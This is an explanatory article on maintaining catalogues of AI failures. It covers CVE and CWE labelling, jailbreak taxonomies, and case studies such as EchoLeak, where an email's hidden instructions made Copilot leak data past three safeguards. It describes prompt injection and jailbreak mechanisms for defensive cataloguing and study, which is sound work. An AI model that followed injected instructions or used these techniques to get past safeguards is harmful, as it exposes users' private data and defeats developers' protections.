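# Keeping a catalogue of AI failures current as attackers find new ones

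## What a failure catalogue is for, and why attackers unsettle it

A failure catalogue is a maintained register of the known ways an AI system fails, with evidence and a status for each. Each record is called an entry. Developers, outside testers and regulators keep such registers, and the idea comes from computer security, which has had a shared public list of software flaws since 1999. An early version for machine learning, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), came from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. More than 200 papers on attacks had appeared in two years, more than engineers or lawyers could follow, so Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues gathered the known failures in one place. They listed eleven kinds that an adversary causes on purpose and six that happen without an adversary. They called the result a "living document" and expected to add to it.

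### Four uses

The most obvious use of a catalogue is to warn people who depend on a system. It also warns other developers, because many flaws are transferable, meaning they affect systems from several developers. Longpre and Appel complain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers who find such a flaw often tell only one company or nobody, so the other affected firms never hear of it.

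Testers can also use a catalogue to check that old failures have not come back in each new version, which software engineers call regression testing. This matters more for AI models than for most software, because retraining a model can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection in a public list of software weaknesses, advises developers to test whenever they adopt a new model or update a model's weights (the numbers that training sets). It also advises running each test several times, because a model can answer the same input differently each time.

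A catalogue with comparable entries also lets staff rank which failures to fix first. Microsoft linked the 2019 table to its "bug bar", a scale that rates machine-learning flaws alongside ordinary software flaws, so that the people who already handled security incidents could use the same procedure for both.

The last and most ambitious use of a catalogue is to help show a regulator, a customer or the developer's own board that a system is safe enough to release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual form for this, the safety case, which is a structured argument supported by a body of evidence. As evidence, the developer can say that it has collected every reported failure and that the current version of the system withstands them all. The strength of that evidence depends on what kinds of failures the catalogue holds.

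### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Attackers have two main ways of making a language model (a system that reads and produces text) misbehave through its input. One is a jailbreak, which is input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards exist to block. For example, a chatbot might refuse a request, as its developer trained it to, but comply when the user asks for the same thing as a speech by a character in a play. A jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful requests is called a universal jailbreak.

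In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads on someone else's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or developer. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score applicants' CVs. One applicant has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

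Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different repairs. Refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, but a screening tool that refuses to score the doctored CV has still let the recruiter down. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that a defence must keep the user's task intact as well as reject the attacker's. The boundary between the two kinds of attack is not always clear, though. Someone who persuades a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has overridden the shop's instructions without bypassing the model's safety training. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, count that as injection even when the attacker types the text directly into the chat.

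The doctored CV also shows the levels at which a catalogue can describe an attack. The hidden line in the CV is an instance, a specific input that worked on a specific system at a specific time. If the applicant worded the line to look like a notice from the recruiter's own software, that trick is a technique, a method anyone can reuse to make instances for other employers and in other languages. A class is a group of techniques that work by the same mechanism. This technique belongs to a class that Damianakis and Psounis call structural spoofing, in which text imitates a source with more authority than its real one. The weakness is the property of the model or product that makes the class possible. Here the model takes in the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as a single run of text, with no enforced boundary between them.

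In practice, people disagree about where an attack ends and a weakness begins, though the scheme is clear in principle. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the list of weaknesses, admitted in *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* (April 2026) that the two remain hard to tell apart for AI. In its entry for prompt injection, MITRE cautions that a jailbreak may have a different root cause.

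### Identifier, type and severity

Conventional software security uses three systems to describe a flaw. The first, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), identifies it. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, each CVE number refers to one specific vulnerability, so people in different organisations know they are discussing the same one. The second, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), classifies the flaw by type. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability; programmers who know the types can look for them before release. The third, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates severity from 0 to 10, with scores of 9 and above rated critical in its current versions. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards agency NIST, states that the score measures severity, not risk. In one AI case,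 an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a platform for managing code. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists that flaw as CVE-2024-3303 under the CWE type for prompt injection, along with the affected versions of GitLab, so customers can check whether theirs is among them. GitLab is a product with numbered versions and a patch, but people disagree about whether the behaviour of a model on its own should get a CVE number.

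### Failures that react to the list

One of the six unintentional failures in the 2019 table is common corruption, in which an image classifier makes mistakes when pictures are tilted or noisy. An engineer records the failure, retrains the classifier on tilted pictures and tests it on a new batch. The result is informative about next month's pictures because they will come from much the same cameras, used by much the same people. Conditions can change, for example if someone installs new cameras, but they don't change because the engineer recorded the failure in a catalogue.

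An attacker can read a published catalogue of failures, assume that the developer has dealt with everything in it, and try something else. Even if the catalogue is private, the attacker can learn something about what the defence catches from each blocked attempt. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds based on the defending model's responses. Within ten rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, with their default safety settings on, revealed every secret that the testers had planted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also revealed them, but took longer.

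A failure report matters more when attackers can reuse what it describes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) illustrates this with a spam filter. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands of them may need only additional training data to fix. A report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter matters more because every spammer can then use it. One can estimate an error rate from a catalogue of ordinary errors, but a catalogue of attacks is closer to a collection of ready-made methods for causing failures.

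Damianakis and Psounis calculate how many strings an attacker could try. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has about 100,000 of them. The number of possible 50-token strings is therefore 100,000 to the 50th power, or about 10^250. Their own collection, merged from twenty public datasets, holds 444,498 distinct attack instructions. Nearly all of the possible strings are gibberish, and nobody knows how many would work. In two public competitions that fed the collection, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their aim. Still, the calculation shows that nobody will complete a catalogue by writing down strings. David C reaches the same conclusion from practice and advises developers against filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a phrase endlessly.

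People who write successful injections reuse a fairly small number of strategies rather than picking tokens at random. Damianakis and Psounis sort these strategies into six mechanisms and suggest that the practical search space is a set of separate regions, one for each way of building an attack. If that is right, a catalogue of classes might come close to complete, which a catalogue of instances never could. They present the six mechanisms as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute, which seems appropriate.

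### A good regression test and poor evidence of safety

Damianakis and Psounis formalise the attacker's problem as finding the input most likely to succeed among all the inputs an attacker could write. Call that input's chance of success S. A tester who replays a catalogue learns only L, the highest chance of success among the listed inputs. L cannot exceed S, because the listed inputs are a subset of all possible inputs. A high L therefore shows that the system is weak, but if L is low, S could still be anywhere from L to 100%.

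Regression testing needs only L. It checks whether a particular old failure has returned, and replaying that failure is enough to tell if the tester repeats the attempt often enough to rule out luck. A claim of safety is about S, so passing the whole catalogue does not establish it. The gap between L and S is likely to be widest where developers have worked hardest on the listed attacks, because that work lowers L directly but lowers S only if it carries over to attacks they have not seen.

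In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and broke through most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences had originally reported near-zero attack success rates (the share of attempts in which an attack works, under stated test conditions). A study by He and colleagues found a smaller gap for prompt injection. On one small open model, the most successful fixed attack against each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. Some of this difference may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones, for reasons of cost, on a subset of 40 that the researchers had picked as vulnerable. Their explanation is still persuasive. Most of the defences checked whether text resembled a known injection, which helps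 a defence score well on a test made of known injections.

Better evidence about S comes from testers who are free to invent attacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might use it. Experts draw up a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team, whose members play the attacker, tries to get them past the safeguards. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. After adjusting for measures such as account bans, the developer has an estimate of how much effort misuse takes, which it uses to argue how much harm to expect. When FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held against every attack it ran, and it reported finding no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000.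 That result depends on the size of the search, and a better-funded attacker may do better. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports two findings from the UK AI Security Institute's testing that a pass mark on a fixed list would have hidden: every system had fallen to a jailbreak, but the time needed for some had risen in six months from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

The catalogue is still useful in a safety case, because a single catalogued attack that works on the current version of a system can disprove a claim that it is safe. It also saves red teams from having to rediscover known techniques, which MITRE recommends adapting to the system under test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* advises keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards so that they do not share blind spots, but they can end up sharing them anyway if both groups learn from the same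 catalogue.

### Three tests for a catalogue

A catalogue's usefulness over time depends on three questions, the first of which is whether its entries stay true. An entry that records a successful attack on a named system may become inaccurate when the developer changes the model, and outsiders may have no way to tell. Cattell and colleagues note that users of a commercial model usually cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce the original problem after a repair.

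Categories should stay usable, so that two people who meet the same new attack file it in the same place, next year as well as now. Even a mature scheme needs upkeep. CWE turned twenty in 2026, and MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) records that its October release added 16 weaknesses to reach a total of 956, retired three, and renamed its "categories" as "groupings" because people kept confusing them with classes. The additions were few, but organisations whose software reads the list had to adapt that software to the renaming.

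It is easy to tell part of what a catalogue is missing if its keepers have a taxonomy of attacks and state which parts they have not covered. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, divides jailbreaks into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. It includes attacks from every category but not for every mechanism. Attacks outside the taxonomy are harder to count. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) reports that its reviewers found no attack of a truly new type among 2,521 distinct attacks, but such a count cannot include attacks that nobody has reported.

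## What to record: a prompt, a technique, a class or a product weakness

How long an entry stays accurate depends on whether it describes a prompt, a technique, a class or a product weakness. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good example of the difference because both the attack and the fix are public.

### EchoLeak at four levels

Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail and files that the employee can open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Copilot from the account of Aim Labs, the research team that found it in January 2025. The attacker sent the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with other material, followed the instructions, and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software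 fetched that address automatically, as it would fetch a picture, so the attacker could read the details from the request without the employee clicking anything.

The attack got past three Microsoft safeguards. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but the email read like a routine business request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. A browser policy blocked requests to unapproved sites, but an approved Microsoft service would forward them. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published the CVE number in June. It told customers that they didn't need to do anything and that it had no evidence of real attacks.

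A maintainer could have written any of these statements in early 2025:

| Level | Statement about EchoLeak | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Aim Labs' email makes Copilot leak data. | False, though it remains true that the email did so in January 2025. |
| Technique | An injection worded as a routine business request gets past Copilot's classifier. | Unknown until someone tests it again. |
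| Technique | A link in one unusual format can carry data out of Copilot. | Probably false, because Microsoft changed how Copilot handles such links. |
| Class | Text in an email can make an assistant send its user's private data to a stranger. | True, including for other companies' products. |
| Weakness | Copilot reads strangers' emails and the user's own files as a single run of text. | Partly true. Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside mail out. |

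Attacks of this class appeared before EchoLeak and continued after it was fixed. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in the same product, Copilot, in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. A year later, researchers reported ShadowLeak, in which an email with invisible instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool find sensitive messages in a Gmail inbox and send them to an outside address. OpenAI fixed it in early August 2025, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

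### What each unit is good for

Only an instance can be replayed exactly, so a maintainer needs instances to confirm a report, check a repair and test later versions. Instances found in hosted services go out of date quickly. The time from discovery or report to fix was about five months for the 2024 Copilot flaw, four for EchoLeak and two for ShadowLeak. For software that customers install, a record tied to a version stays accurate. GCVE lists the GitLab flaw CVE-2024-3303 as affecting version 17.6 until 17.6.5, and 17.6.4 will always be vulnerable. Outsiders usually cannot see the versions of hosted services, so the maintainer must rely on the test date. A catalogue of instances alone would help little against a reworded attack email.

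Recording techniques lets a red team write new attacks for its own product. Techniques go out of date unevenly, since one vendor may block a trick that another doesn't know about. A list of techniques doesn't show where each has worked or how much damage it did. An injection worded as a business request is much more harmful when the assistant can read private files than when it can only summarise public web pages.

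A class entry lets a maintainer recognise a repeat and warn other vendors who have built something similar. It needs revision only if the mechanism turns out to work differently from what people thought. But nobody can test a class directly. If an entry records that emails can make assistants leak data but includes no instances, developers can't use it to check a repair, and it gives a sceptical manager no reason to pay for one.

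Weakness entries are most useful to the people who design a product. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside content from trusted content and limiting what the model may do with material from each source. Such a change could stop many techniques at once. Without it, fixing an individual flaw leaves the weakness in place. GitLab published its fix for CVE-2024-3303 in February 2025, then published another flaw with the same weakness label in October 2026. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists the second flaw as CVE-2026-96893. It allowed a logged-in user to insert text into an AI agent's instructions and cause it to run commands in other users' names. Weakness entries provide no basis for ranking, because almost every product that puts outside text into a prompt has the weakness to some degree.

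### What the public record of EchoLeak contains

A CVE record is more specific than a weakness and usually less specific than a technique. GCVE (2025) reproduces EchoLeak's one-sentence description, which is roughly that an outsider could use AI command injection to get information out of Copilot over a network. The description does not mention the email, the three safeguards or how the data left.

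In EchoLeak's record, the field for affected versions contains a dash marked "affected", and no field gives an end date. Only a code in Microsoft's severity rating and a tag on a link show that the flaw was fixed. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will try a flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026, eighteen months after the fix, its estimate for EchoLeak was still about 7%, higher than for 94% of the flaws it scores, although no customer could still have been running the flawed version.

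Other parts of the record have changed or are in dispute. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows that in August 2025 the flaw's weakness label was CWE-77, command injection. By November 2026 it was CWE-74, a broader label for injection of any kind. Microsoft rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and NIST rates it 7.5. Only Microsoft counted effects beyond Copilot itself and a small effect on data integrity.

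Brief records also make repeats hard to recognise. In October 2025 Microsoft disclosed one flaw in Copilot Chat and another in Copilot for Word. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59286* (2025) and *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) give both flaws the same one-sentence description, label and score of 9.3. The flaws may belong to the same class as EchoLeak, but the records give neither a technique nor a class, so a reader cannot tell.

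### Whether model behaviour should get a CVE number

EchoLeak qualified for a CVE number because a product leaked data. It is less clear whether a jailbreak should get one if it makes a model write something its developer trained it to refuse but leaks no data.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. A model is a file of numbers that other software loads and runs. According to NVIDIA, a proposed CVE for a model usually turns out to describe a flaw in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or a statistical behaviour such as memorising training data or giving way to a hostile prompt. NVIDIA does not consider such statistical behaviour a vulnerability, because the model is applying its parameters as trained. It compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an application's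 queries. The database works as designed, and the fault lies in the application that passed the commands on.

NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model in any candidate failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the issue is specific enough to that model that a number would help users find and fix it. It thinks the answer to both is almost always no, and that assigning a number would only repeat that models are open to known kinds of attack. It makes an exception for a model whose training data was deliberately poisoned to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), because users can identify that particular model file and stop using it.

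The comparison with SQL injection is the weakest part of the argument. A web developer can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models offer no equivalent, and MITRE notes that a model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious. This is why David C denied, in the title of the National Cyber Security Centre post, that prompt injection is SQL injection. The application developers whom NVIDIA holds responsible can limit the damage but cannot fix the cause. More failures may also qualify under NVIDIA's second question than the company expects. If a universal jailbreak works on one version of a model and fails on the next, it is specific to a version, and giving it a number would help businesses that build on the model decide whether to upgrade.

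Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that the CVE system's limits leave some AI risks untracked, and calls for a catalogue and identifiers for them. Its main examples are backdoored models and poisoned datasets, however, and NVIDIA already treats backdoored models as a possible exception. Writing for the security company Zafran, Keller argues more broadly in *No CVE, no problem?* that without a shared identifier, researchers describe the same flaw in different words across blogs and advisories, security teams struggle to merge the duplicates, and automated scanners have nothing specific to look for. Keller's example is a set of seven ChatGPT issues that could leak personal data.

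#### What the rules allow

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), organisations that assign CVE numbers may not refuse one solely because the technology is AI or a cloud service. Many of these organisations are vendors numbering flaws in their own products. The CVE Program (2024) presented this technology-neutral approach as one of three main changes at a workshop in October 2024. The current version of the rules took effect on 25 August.

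Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability depends on how one reads the definition. The first half requires a weakness in a product that can be exploited to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. EchoLeak clearly meets that requirement, but a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text probably does not. The second half covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", and a developer's rule that its model must refuse certain requests could count as such a policy.

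Under another clause, however, getting past a detection technique that is "inherently imperfect" should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Someone who sees safety training as an imperfect filter will conclude that most jailbreaks don't count. If an assigning organisation cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign a number anyway, so that people can discuss the issue.

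Under a rule about shared functionality, if a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product, and a secure way of using that other product exists, each vulnerable implementation gets its own number. If no secure way exists, a single number covers them all. For language models, the answer depends on whether anyone can build securely on a model that cannot separate instructions from data, which is still an open question. When the assigning organisation is uncertain, it should give each implementation a separate number. In practice, this favours numbering applications, as NVIDIA prefers, though for a different reason.

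The programme has been slow to produce its own advice on AI. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) show that a working group was drafting a position in January 2025. By October the group had a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers, and it stressed that most issues arise in applications of models. Keller reports the group's early conclusion that an injection that merely evades a detector generally should not qualify, but one that exposes personal data can. The August 2026 rules contain no separate test for model behaviour. Two of the programme's other AI projects in 2026, a July forum and a pilot for frontier AI companies, concern the use of AI to find flaws.

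Vendors set their own limits on which flaws get CVE numbers. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy, and it generally does not reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers. A flaw like ShadowLeak would therefore normally get no number, although Microsoft gave one to EchoLeak, a hosted flaw of the same class. If a vendor declines to assign a number to a flaw that a researcher has published, a supervising body in the CVE Program must judge the case itself and, if it finds a vulnerability, have another organisation assign one.

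NVIDIA is largely right that CVE numbers help most when a customer can check whether it has the affected product and then do something about it. But the keepers of a failure catalogue have no reason to adopt the same limits. They can give model-level failures their own identifiers and add a CVE number where one exists. They should not assume a flaw is minor because it has no CVE number, since the vendor's policy may be the only reason.

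### CWE-1427, the weakness behind some prompt injections

CWE-1427, MITRE's entry for prompt injection, is titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and MITRE published it that November in version 4.16 of the list. Two other contributors had sent in material on prompt injection in 2023, according to a page of the same name from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre.

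In MITRE's first example, a user types in the identifiers of two weaknesses, and a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between them. An attacker can add an instruction after the second identifier. MITRE suggests accepting only input in the exact format of an identifier, which works because a valid identifier can't contain an instruction. A program that summarises emails can't use the same fix, because any sentence might legitimately appear in an email.

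The entry is narrower than its nickname, "prompt injection", which MITRE describes as a name for an attack that may exploit this weakness or others. MITRE also warns that another label may fit better if the product should never have trusted the source of the text, as can happen when instructions arrive in a web page or an email. EchoLeak is arguably such a case. Some of its harm also came from Copilot's output, and MITRE has a separate entry, CWE-1426, for products that fail to check a model's output.

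Organisations apply the CWE-1427 label inconsistently. CIRCL listed 29 vulnerabilities under it in mid-November 2026. The full CVE list already had about 327,000 records earlier that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). A search for the label would miss EchoLeak but find a flaw in Eclipse Theia, a programming tool, in which instructions hidden in a code repository could make the AI leak data through images. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists that flaw under both CWE-1427 and a label for including functionality from an untrusted source. vuln.today's page on CWE-1427 also includes an installer for building-control software that can load an attacker's file in place of the real one. That flaw has no apparent connection with language models, and somebody may have mistyped CWE-427, the entry for unsafe search paths.

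MITRE has updated the entry's examples, references and relationships since 2024, but CIRCL's history shows no change to its description. The way individual records use that definition has changed over those two years.

### Linked records, with the class as the anchor

A maintainer should keep linked records of classes, techniques, instances and weaknesses, organised around the class. The class entry describes the mechanism and rarely changes. Techniques sit under it, and each technique has dated instances that give the system, the version if known, and the result. The class entry also links to the weaknesses thought to make it possible. When a vendor fixes a weakness, the maintainer adds a new dated result and leaves the old one unchanged. For EchoLeak, a later failed attempt would be listed beside the January 2025 success, and the class entry would need no edit.

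A maintainer could instead organise the catalogue by weakness, as the CVE and CWE lists do when they attach a type to each flaw. This is hard when the right label is uncertain. Nobody disputes what EchoLeak did, but Microsoft has already changed the attack's official weakness label once, and two or three others would be defensible. A catalogue organised by that label would have had to move the case. If each entry only links to a weakness, the maintainer can change the link and keep a note of the earlier judgement.

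Links also preserve detail that a single number leaves out. Under the CVE rules, conditions that depend on one another count as one vulnerability, so EchoLeak's whole chain has one CVE number, even though a safeguard at any of several points could have stopped it. At the CVE Program's July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys asked that vulnerability data show how attackers combine flaws. In a catalogue with technique entries, a developer could look up each bypass and check whether their product has the same gap.

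A broad class can, however, hide differences that matter to a defender. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both used an email to make an assistant send private data to a stranger. In EchoLeak, the user's software started the request that carried the data, so a strict browser policy could have blocked it. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that it might never appear in the monitoring of the user's browser or the company's computers. A security team that knew only the class might install monitoring that would miss ShadowLeak.

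A label can also suggest the wrong fix. In its guide to CWE-1427, the code-scanning company Corgea advises developers to convert characters such as angle brackets and quotation marks into harmless codes before putting user input into a prompt. This is a standard defence for web pages, where those characters have a special function, but it does very little against an attack written in plain English, which doesn't need them.

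The objection defeats a catalogue made up only of classes, but it has less force against linked records if the maintainer notes the differences that affect defence. For this class, each technique entry should state where the outgoing request starts, what private data the assistant can reach and whether the user has to click. Those three facts distinguish ShadowLeak from EchoLeak, and EchoLeak from the Copilot flaw of 2024. If a difference changes which defence works across many techniques, it may justify splitting the class, which is a category design decision. A difference in wording alone does not justify a split, because an attacker can easily reword the next email.

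## Classifying attacks so that the categories last

A class entry stays accurate longer than an entry for a single instance, but classes need upkeep too. The quickest way to fit in a new attack is often to redefine a category that hundreds of old records already use, which can change what those records mean.

### Four ways to sort the same attack

A maintainer could file EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, by the attacker's goal (stealing private data) or by its point of entry (email). The maintainer could also file it by the defences it bypassed (Microsoft's injection classifier, link filter and browser policy) or by its mechanism (an instruction disguised as a routine business request).

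Attackers' goals change least. People will still want to steal data in ten years, so almost any new attack will fit an existing goal. But knowing the goal doesn't help developers much in fixing the weakness. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, point out that very different manipulations end up under one risk label, such as policy evasion. A developer who learns that policy evasion works 20% of the time can't tell whether to defend first against encoded text or role play.

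Categories named after a defence go out of date fastest, because vendors keep changing their defences, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak. Categories named after a point of entry last longer, but they multiply as products gain features, and an attacker can often use the same disguised instruction in an email, a web page or a shared document.

An attack's mechanism is the best basis for the main categories. Mechanisms depend on how models process text, which changes more slowly than products do. Knowing the mechanism also helps testers create new instances and developers see what to fix. The reviewers in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* did not find a truly new type of attack, which is some evidence that mechanisms last.

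Sorting attacks by mechanism is difficult because a mechanism can be partly a theory about why an attack works, and theories differ. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) also sorts jailbreaks by mechanism, but into seven families where Maple and colleagues have four. When an attacker breaks a harmful request into fragments that the model later puts back together, Giarrusso and colleagues classify the attack as overloading the model's attention, while Maple and colleagues classify it as composition. The two groups agree on what the attacker does to the text but disagree about why it works. Defining categories by the visible manipulation is therefore safer, because the manipulation stays the same if researchers change their explanation.

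The other three bases are still useful as separate fields on each entry. Maple and colleagues treat the type of harm and the type of attack as independent, since one manipulation can be used for many harmful requests. A maintainer who records goal, entry point and defence separately can list every email attack, or every attack that leaks data, without basing the categories on those fields.

### From three overlapping classes to seventeen leaves

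The MLCommons jailbreak taxonomy is a good example to follow because the consortium has published three versions in a year and explained its reasons.

#### Version 0.5, October 2025

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) divides jailbreaks of language models into three classes. Template-based attacks wrap a request in ready-made text, such as a fictional scene. Encoding-based attacks disguise the request, for example in a cipher or in a language with little training data. Optimisation-based attacks use a computer to search for input that works.

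They warned that an attack might belong to more than one class, and in their own lists a published attack called Don't Say No appears under both templates and optimisation. The overlap was unavoidable because the first two classes describe what the text looks like and the third describes how the attacker found it, so a template produced by a computer search fits both descriptions.

#### Version 0.7, February 2026

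Maple and colleagues replaced the three classes with a tree that classifies attacks solely by how the attacker manipulates one prompt. The tree has four families, which divide into eight categories and then into seventeen leaves, the most specific level. MLCommons presented this version as groundwork and published no benchmark scores with it.

| Family | What the attacker manipulates | How the family divides |
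|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Spelling or wording, while keeping the meaning | Plain edits; edits designed for reuse |
| Encoding abuse | The form in which the text is represented | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt carriers | Open instructions or roles that override the rules | Direct overrides; role play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | The arrangement of parts within the prompt | Misleading context; assembly from fragments |

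Every attack must go to exactly one leaf so that attacks can be counted by category. If reviewers could give an attack two labels, the category counts would add up to more than the number of attacks, and a category's share would depend partly on how freely each reviewer assigned labels. Every branching point also has one written criterion for telling its branches apart. If one branch depended on format and its neighbour on intent, a new attack could fit both.

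Maple and colleagues set six requirements. Besides a single leaf and a single criterion, they limited the scheme to single prompts, put mechanism at the top level, required runnable examples for every category, and aimed to cover all the major types of attack. None of the eight earlier schemes they compared met more than three requirements, while theirs met all six. That result is not very informative, since they wrote the requirements to suit their own benchmark.

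Their method of building the tree is more widely useful. They collected attacks from literature published between 2015 and 2025, drafted the four families from existing knowledge, and tried to place every attack. They flagged any attack that fitted two leaves, fitted none, or fitted one only if they made the leaf's definition vague. They tried tightening the definitions first and split or merged categories only if that failed, then placed the whole collection again and logged the change. They stopped when a full round produced no changes, every leaf had a real example, and no attack needed a catch-all category.

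If an attack still fits nowhere, the proposed procedure is for the maintainer to state exactly what is new about it, look for other attacks that use the same trick, add a trial branch and sort the collection again. The maintainer keeps the branch only if it explains something the old tree did not. Looking for further examples is a sensible precaution, because otherwise each odd attack could get its own category.

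They also want later versions to grow by adding leaves, without changing the meaning of the levels above or moving attacks already filed. This is the most important rule for anyone comparing results over time.

However, one division in the scheme breaks its own rule that a prompt's category should depend only on what someone can observe in the prompt. The scheme separates plain edits, which an attacker makes by hand for one prompt, from edits designed for reuse, which usually come from automated rewriting. A person and a program could produce the same paraphrase, so a maintainer who receives only the text can't tell which category it belongs in.

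The change from version 0.5 also left some attacks without a category. Version 0.5 treated translation into languages with little training data as a subtype of encoding, but version 0.7 excludes multilingual attacks from its scope. It also excludes multi-turn conversations and prompt injection through outside material. These limits suit a benchmark, because its designers can choose what to test. A failure catalogue has to cover whatever people report, so its maintainer would need more branches.

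#### Version 1.0, October 2026

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* kept the tree unchanged. The benchmark team implemented twelve attacks and assigned each to a leaf by its dominant mechanism. They later left one attack out of the analysis because their automated judge could not handle it properly, so the category for misleading context has no result.

The results suggest that the middle level of the tree is the most useful for reporting, because an average for each family would hide the differences within it. Role play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, while direct overrides, in the same family, stayed below 15%. In another family, wrappers and schemas, which put a request inside a rigid format, reached 32.8%, while encoding tricks stayed below 15%.

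Stable categories remove only one obstacle to comparing scores between versions. Attacks reduced the share of safe responses by an average of 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0. MLCommons warns against reading the smaller drop as an improvement in safety, because the systems, the starting prompts, the attacks and the judge had all changed.

The agreement figures in version 1.0 measure only how consistently reviewers judged a model's answers. Nine reviewers independently judged 40 responses. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, their reliability score was 0.88 for whether a response was unsafe, 0.54 for whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and 0.63 for whether it gave practical help. The benchmark paper gives no figure for how often two people assign an attack to the same leaf, and outsiders cannot work one out because MLCommons keeps the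 attacks private.

That is a serious gap, because the rule of one leaf per attack achieves little if two people choose different leaves. The reviewers agreed much more on the overall verdict than on its parts, and people using a taxonomy may likewise agree more on an attack's family than on its leaf. A maintainer should measure agreement separately for families, categories and leaves, and report results only at the levels where people agree well.

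### How OWASP and ATLAS have changed

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has ranked the top ten risks for applications built on language models since 2023. It designed the list to draw attention to risks, and the entries classify them in different ways. Prompt injection is a method of attack, misinformation is an outcome, and the supply chain is a point of entry. EchoLeak would fit under both prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure.

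OWASP has published three editions of its list. The 2025 edition added system prompt leakage and a category for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that many products use to search documents. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that model theft dropped off the list that year, whereas The Cyber Panel (2025), a blog, reports that it was merged into a broader category. The difference matters to anyone who has old records of model theft and needs to know whether a current category covers them.

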